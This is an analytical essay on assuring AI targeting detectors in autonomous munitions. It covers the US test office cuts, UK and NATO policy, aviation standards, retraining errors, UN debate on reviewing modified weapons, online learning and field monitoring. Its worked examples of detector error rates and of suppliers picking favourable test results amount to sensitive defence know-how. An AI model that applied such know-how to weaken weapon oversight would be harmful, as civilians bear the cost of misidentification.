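The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which issued the 2024 manual, lost most of its staff less than six months after the manual took effect. Congress created the position in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in testing or in combat. The director oversees the services' tests and reports to both the Secretary of Defense and Congress, so someone other than a weapon's sponsor judges whether it works.

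In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that the law did not require and to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. An official told DefenseScoop that it had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel at the time. A letter opposing the cuts from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a higher starting figure, 126 civilian positions, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress. The GAO counted authorised positions, many of which were presumably vacant.

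The list of programmes under the office's oversight also shrank, from 265 to 173, but the number of programmes per authorised civilian position still rose from 2.1 to about 5.8. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight".

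A weapon like the munition might never have come before the office. Many new systems use a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, and in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 efforts on that route. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that the route falls outside the office's formal mandate. The GAO made no formal recommendations, but asked whether Congress should add the route to that mandate.

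These findings cover weapons of every kind, and they do not show that any AI-enabled weapon passed a test it should have failed. But a shortage of experts is likely to affect the testing of learned components more than most other testing. An inexperienced tester can see that a missile missed, but may not know to check whether the test frames came from the same vehicles as the training frames. Outsiders will also find it harder to judge the office's work because, according to the letter, the Department had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026.

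### Pressure to approve faster

ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memorandum of 28 September 2026 on weapons that defend against drones. It requires approvers to treat delay as a risk, reuse other organisations' test results, and grant interim approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the reviewer has the necessary information. The memorandum does not cover the munition, but the Department may later approve other autonomous systems in a similar way.

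Delay can be dangerous, since a base without a defence may lose people to a drone attack. Ten days may be enough for a lawyer to read a good assurance case, but it is not enough to run a trial that the supplier left out, so it matters a great deal whether "necessary information" includes that trial. Reusing results is sensible if the second user has the same system and the same operating envelope. According to the Department's release, carried in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, services may skip a repeated safety review only for the same system, configuration and use case. For test data, the release uses the looser phrase "comparable decisions". An official in a snowy country who has not seen the error rates for each condition might think a summer trial of the munition is comparable.

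Independent testing may also become harder to maintain. On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a proposed command for autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the project's leaders issued further deadlines two months later. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the project will try an acquisition process that stresses rapid testing and fielding, and that one task force is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. People who both test and deploy a weapon will learn about its faults quickly, but they also have a reason to overlook them.

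### The United Kingdom and NATO

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI. Its cover note sets the aim of adopting AI "at pace" while assuring staff, Parliament and the public that the armed forces are doing so safely and responsibly. The directive puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022, one of which, reliability, requires systems to "perform as expected, within acceptable performance parameters".

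A weapon can perform as expected and still be unacceptable. If the munition's detector wrongly marks 20% of civilian vehicles in snow, as its supplier predicted, someone still has to decide whether 20% is too many. The US wording, "as anticipated", also does not require the anticipated performance to be acceptable.

The UK Ministry of Defence relies on people within its own organisations to apply JSP 936. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the work of its Responsible AI Senior Officers, who oversee how the policy is applied. Military lawyers separately review new weapons. A handbook by the UK's Defence AI Centre can give suppliers a better idea of the evidence they need. The law firm Burges Salmon considers the handbook an important indication of how the ministry expects suppliers to design, evidence and assure AI systems.

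NATO's 2021 principles commit its members to giving AI systems "explicit, well-defined use cases" and testing the systems within them. This wording is closer to an operating envelope than the British or American phrases. But NATO leaves certification largely to existing procedures, many of them national, so two allies could reach different decisions from the same evidence on the munition.

### What civil aviation offers

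Civil aviation is also still writing its rules for learned components. The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems and equipment that use machine learning. It comes from a joint committee set up in 2019 by SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish technical standards for the industry. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. The committee's slides (SAE International, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE has since listed it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

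EASA, the European aviation regulator, has published a concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 systems work with a person as a team. Software that puts marks on an analyst's screen would roughly correspond to Level 1. The munition's autonomous mode would correspond to Level 3, advanced automation, which the paper does not cover.

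A military buyer could borrow much from aviation certification, particularly the controls on data and the checks that the chip runs the tested model. But targeting software is harder to certify. Engineers building a runway detector can list the world's runways, which nobody disguises, whereas they can't list every military target, and an enemy may disguise its own. A vehicle's legal status may also depend on its owner and its use, which don't matter when identifying a runway. Airlines fly the same routes every day and report faults, so engineers can compare predictions with experience, but a war may begin in a place where no munition has flown. And an aviation authority certifies someone else's aircraft, while a defence ministry usually approves weapons that it wants for itself.

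### How a legal reviewer should read the evidence

The reviewer needs to know what each reported number measures, but she does not need to understand the network's weights. If a report gives an accuracy of 98%, she should ask whether that figure is per frame or per vehicle, what the test conditions were, and how far the true rate could be from the measured one. She can then use the answers to estimate how many mistakes to expect per flight.

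An averaged score is the easiest weakness to spot, and an analysis of the failures shows whether they are concentrated in one type of vehicle. Suppose 45 of the detector's 60 false positives were farm tractors, which made up only 150 of the 3,000 civilian vehicles. The false-positive rate is then 30% for tractors and about 0.5% for everything else. If half the civilian vehicles in the box were tractors at harvest time, the overall rate would be about 15%. If the report lists no failures, the reviewer should ask for them before reading further.

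She should also find out who chose the test data. Suppose a supplier has a detector with a true false-positive rate of 3%, tests it on five sets of 500 civilian vehicles and reports only the best result. The reported rate will typically be about 2.1%, even though no one falsified a number. Finally, she should compare the main claim with the envelope. A summer trial, however good, does not support a claim of "all weather" performance.

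She can then approve the weapon, restrict it or refuse it. A restriction is useful only if a commander can check it before launch and it covers the gap in the evidence. "Use with caution near civilians" does neither. An interim approval makes sense when the missing evidence concerns something the restrictions already exclude, such as winter trials for a munition that may fly only in summer. It makes much less sense when the missing evidence concerns the permitted use, as it does with the ambulances.

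Based on the evidence in the short case, the reviewer should refuse the autonomous mode over the road with fifty civilian vehicles. She could allow it in the box in summer daylight if there are at most four civilian vehicles, at least 20% of the vehicles are military, and every vehicle in the column has been identified shortly before launch. If reconnaissance can't tell an ambulance from a troop carrier, the last condition can't be met, and she should refuse the autonomous mode there too until the developer has trial results on ambulances. The detector might still be acceptable on an analyst's screen, but that use needs its own case, with evidence of how many wrong marks the analysts catch.

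## When the model or the battlefield changes after approval

The reviewer approved one set of weights for use in the box in summer daylight. If the enemy starts painting stripes on its armoured vehicles, the detector will miss more of them, and the developer will want to retrain it on pictures of striped vehicles. The new version may find those vehicles but do worse on others that the old one handled well, so the earlier trial results do not apply to it.

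### Why retraining can undo what worked

The detector uses the same weights for every image, so a developer can't adjust the ones for camouflaged tanks and leave the rest alone. Detector B from the snow example shows what can go wrong:

*z* = 6*t* + *m* − 3.5

A tank under a net shows no turret shape (*t* = 0) but has fresh tracks around it (*m* = 1). It scores 0.08, and the detector misses it. The developer now retrains on pictures of netted tanks. Only the weight on *m* and the constant can raise the score of such a picture, and each training step raises both by the same amount. Once each has risen by 1.5, the detector is

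*z* = 6*t* + 2.5*m* − 2

The netted tank now scores 0.62, so the detector marks it. The detector also marks a delivery van in the snow that has the same two features. The old version correctly did not mark the van. Testers who only repeated the original trial at the summer firing range would find nothing wrong, because the new version still gives tanks more than 0.99 and civilian vehicles 0.12 there.

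No weights could separate the netted tank from the van using these two features. A real network can learn further features that do, but only if those features reduce its errors on the training pictures. Engineers call a severe loss of earlier abilities "catastrophic forgetting", and they usually guard against it by mixing old pictures with the new ones. This protects only the abilities needed for the kinds of cases in the old pictures. Training again from scratch doesn't remove the problem either, because even a new random seed can change which mistakes a network makes.

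### Checking an update

The developer should first record which pictures it added or removed, whether the training program or the threshold changed, and cryptographic fingerprints of the old and new weights. Otherwise nobody can later establish which version made a mistake. Testers then run both versions on the same fixed set of vehicles and compare the results vehicle by vehicle.

The table shows a possible result for 1,000 civilian vehicles.

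| | New version marks it | New version leaves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version marks it | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Old version leaves it | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Both versions have a false-positive rate of 2%, but the update corrected 15 of the old version's 20 errors and introduced 15 new ones. A commander should still expect one wrong mark over the road with fifty civilian vehicles, but the number of people at risk may be very different. If all 20 vehicles that the old version wrongly marked were tractors with one person in each, 20 people were at risk. If the 15 new errors are minibuses carrying ten people each, 155 people are at risk, including the five in the tractors that are still marked. A commander who avoided farmland at harvest time would be taking the wrong precaution, and an analyst who had learned to distrust marks on tractors would be watching for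 the wrong vehicle.

Someone should therefore look at each of the 15 new mistakes. Some may be trivial, such as a score that moved from 0.49 to 0.51 across a threshold of 0.5. Others may share a cause, which is more worrying.

Testing both versions on the same vehicles also makes it easier to detect a decline. If an update corrected eight mistakes and introduced 22, the total would rise from 20 to 34. If each version were tested on a different 1,000 vehicles, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 5% of the time. With the same vehicles, testers can consider just the 30 results that changed. If improvements and declines were equally likely, those results would split at least as unevenly as 22 to eight about 1.6% of the time.

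Even if the testing authority keeps its test pictures secret, it should regularly add new ones and count submissions. If an inadequate detector has a 5% chance of passing, a supplier who submits ten such versions has about a 40% chance that at least one passes, assuming the results are independent.

The old test set contains no striped vehicles, so testers need new pictures of them and of civilian vehicles from the same area. To show a false-positive rate below 2% in the new conditions, they would again need to test 149 civilian vehicles without an error. An official needs these results to decide sensibly whether the update requires a new legal review.

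### Which changes call for a new legal review

Article 36 requires states to review "new" weapons and does not mention modifications. States known to conduct reviews generally treat a modified weapon as new if the change affects its behaviour in a legally significant way, and the ICRC takes a similar view. In its December 2025 draft, the UN expert group on autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) called for a review of any further development or modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. By September 2026, "substantial" had replaced "significant" in the draft.

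Russia wanted to delete the clause on modifications. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate called the clause superfluous because legal review already covers modifications. Pakistan replied that reviewing modifications matters more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Switzerland also wanted to keep the clause, because the paragraph on new weapons did not explicitly cover changes to existing ones. Ukraine made the same distinction and, according to the transcript, called the clause an important safeguard against misuse of technology.

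Russia is right that the clause adds nothing to the law if every state already reads Article 36 broadly. Chile, which called the clause non-negotiable, agreed that the article requires a new review when a modification alters how a weapon functions. But a state that reads the article narrowly could retrain the detector every week and say that it had bought no new weapon. An explicit clause would be useful because it would make that position harder to defend.

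Delegations that accepted the clause disagreed about the threshold. The United Arab Emirates wanted to keep "substantial" so that minor amendments would not automatically trigger a review. This matters in practice because a force that updates its detector weekly could not wait ten days for legal review each time. New Zealand objected that a state may need a review to find out whether a modification has a substantial impact. It preferred to drop the qualifier or to cover modifications that "may affect" the relevant functions, though it also suggested "material". The United Kingdom favoured "material" too, because lawyers who review weapons know that standard better.

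The update with 15 new mistakes shows why New Zealand's objection is serious. Under any of the three adjectives, a supplier could point to the unchanged 2% and argue that the impact was too small to matter. States could meet the objection by requiring a quick comparison of errors for every update, and a full legal review only when the differences exceed limits they set in advance.

The United States proposed either deleting the clause or tying it to the result of the earlier review. Under its wording, states should review a modification that could leave a permitted weapon with no lawful use or substantially alter the circumstances of its lawful use. The munition's reviewer would then have something definite to check, because her approval already lists those circumstances. If the new version marks minibuses, she can ask whether the limit of four civilian vehicles in the box is still strict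 enough.

The chair's revised draft of 3 September used "material" throughout because, he explained, words such as "substantially" carried "unhelpful ambiguity". The same day, Peru welcomed the fact that the draft kept reviews of modified systems. Shortly before adoption, Türkiye said that legal reviews were in paragraph 37. United Nations transcripts record all three statements.

"Material" is therefore the most likely word in the adopted clause, but last-minute changes make this uncertain, and only the adopted report can confirm the wording. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed references to design and development, which could have affected a clause about "further development". It also lists predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability among the deletions. The loss of traceability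 matters for updates because investigators need to know which version was running when a munition struck.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants in the January consultation argued that the clause should also call for new training and technical support after modifications, because AI systems change continually. Operators would need that training after the munition's update, even if a lawyer decided that no new review was necessary.

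### Learning during use

The munition's weights stay fixed in flight, but another weapon might keep adjusting its weights as it operates, which engineers call online learning. The legal risk depends on what such a weapon learns. A gun that learns to aim further ahead of fast vehicles changes how it hits a target, but a detector that keeps learning changes which vehicles it marks.

A detector that kept training in flight would also need labels, and there is usually nobody there to supply them. If it trained on its own labels over a road where one vehicle in 50 is military, about 20 of every 39 pictures it labelled "armoured" would show civilian vehicles, and training on those pictures would make it more likely to mislabel similar vehicles.

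To approve a weapon that keeps learning in the field, a reviewer would have to consider in advance every version that the learning might produce. This may be possible if the developer tightly limits the learning, but probably not otherwise. Many lawyers and engineers therefore propose repeated reviews during deployment. The state would approve the initial version for a limited set of situations, monitor it and review it again at intervals.

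A state can lawfully rely on repeated reviews only within limits, because a later review cannot make an earlier attack lawful. If a weapon learned on Monday to mark minibuses as targets and reviewers examined it on Friday, it would have operated for days under an approval that no longer described it. At each review, the state needs good reason to believe that the weapon will stay within the law until the next one. How long the state can wait between reviews depends on how much legal risk the learning can add.

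Suppose the false-positive rate is 2%, the limit is 2.5%, and the rate can rise by at most 0.1 percentage points per flight. Reviewers must then return after no more than five flights. The developer might be able to guarantee such a bound by letting the software adjust only a brightness setting, within a range that testers have already covered. Nobody knows how to give a comparable guarantee for unrestricted changes to a large detector's weights, so no interval between reviews is short enough, and the state should freeze the weights. It can still record video during flights, retrain the detector on the ground and check the result as an ordinary update.

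The GGE on LAWS draft contained a measure against a weapon "significantly" modifying its own mission parameters, and the measure expressly covered changes made "through real-time machine learning". Participants in the January consultation raised concerns about the word "significantly". Before adoption, Türkiye said it understood the measure to permit autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person had already authorised.

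The term "mission parameters" may be a bigger problem than the adverb. It would normally be read as covering the area, the duration and the permitted types of target. A detector could learn to mark minibuses while its order still read "armoured vehicles only", and one could argue that no parameter had changed. The measure would work better if it also covered changes to the function that determines which objects meet the parameters.

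### Monitoring in the field

The munition can become unsuitable without being modified, for example when snow falls or the enemy starts moving ammunition in delivery vans. A clause about modifications does not cover these changes, so the approval has to account for them separately. The reviewer could set the approval to expire at the end of summer, and suspend it earlier if staff report a new kind of camouflage or a sharp increase in civilian traffic.

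Monitoring should reveal changes that nobody anticipated, but true outcomes are hard to observe after a strike. The munition destroys its camera along with the target, and the wreck may lie on ground the enemy holds. If investigators can identify the vehicle in only 30 of 100 strikes and find that three were civilian, the share of all 100 strikes that hit civilian vehicles could be anywhere from 3% to 73%, because nobody knows what the other 70 vehicles were. The 10% rate among the identified vehicles may not hold for the rest, since witnesses report some places much more than others and the 30 are therefore unlikely to be a random sample. A force that assumed every unidentified vehicle was military would record any strikes on civilian vehicles among them as successes.

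Even complete strike reports would show only what share of the struck vehicles were military, not how many civilian vehicles the detector correctly ignored or how many tanks it missed.

A better method is to run the detector on unarmed reconnaissance drones and have people identify a random sample of the vehicles by other means, such as longer observation or reports from the ground. If staff identified 500 civilian vehicles a week, they could raise an alarm whenever the detector had marked at least 17 of them. At the usual 2% rate, this would cause false alarms in about 3% of weeks. If the rate doubled to 4%, staff would have about a 78% chance of noticing in the first week. The same drones could run a new version in the background before anyone relied on it, and staff could examine each vehicle on which the two versions disagreed.

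Investigators also need records from the munition itself. Utrecht University's delegate proposed in September that states keep operational logs sufficient to "recount and review" how a weapon functioned. The munition would have to send its last images, the scores and the version number before impact. Jamming could block the transmission, so the log may be missing for some of the attacks that most need an explanation.

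### Changes approved in advance

Regulators of medical devices face a similar conflict between careful review and frequent updates. Since December 2022, US law has expressly allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a device together with a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they could create. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

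A plan for the munition might look like this.

| Change | What the plan requires |
|---|---|
| More training pictures of armoured vehicles in new paint | Release if the update passes the agreed tests |
| Lower decision threshold | Approval by the official who set the error limits |
| New camera | New trial |
| Use in winter | New trial and a revised approval |
| Supply lorries added as targets | New legal review |

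The agreed tests for new paint could require that the upper confidence limit on the false-positive rate stays at or below 2.5%, and that no type of civilian vehicle receives more than five additional wrong marks. The update that began marking 15 minibuses would fail, even though its average had not changed. Setting these limits beforehand makes it harder to relax them when commanders are waiting for the update.

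The comparison with medicine is limited because doctors can often learn from a biopsy or the patient's later health whether the software was right. Military users may not get such confirmation, and an enemy can change how its forces look to defeat an update. A military update plan therefore needs an expiry date and a rule for returning to the previous version.

Developers can update more freely when other safeguards limit the consequences of a mistake. Learned software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses for experiments, in 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. Safety pilots on board could take control if an update went wrong, a safeguard the munition lacks. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reported that the pilots did not need to take control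 during the practice dogfights.

Developers have had to work at a similar pace during the war in Ukraine, when contractors retrained Project Maven's models overnight. Some of the checks on the munition's update could also be finished in a night. At a tenth of a second per vehicle, a computer can test the update on the 3,000 civilian and 1,000 armoured vehicles from the original trials in about seven minutes, and a person could examine 15 new mistakes before morning. But finding and identifying 149 civilian vehicles in the new conditions would probably take days.

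Until that trial is complete, the new version could run on an analyst's screen or on drones that only follow an object a pilot has selected. The munition's autonomous mode should keep the old version. It will miss more of the striped tanks, but the commander knows its error rate on civilian vehicles.
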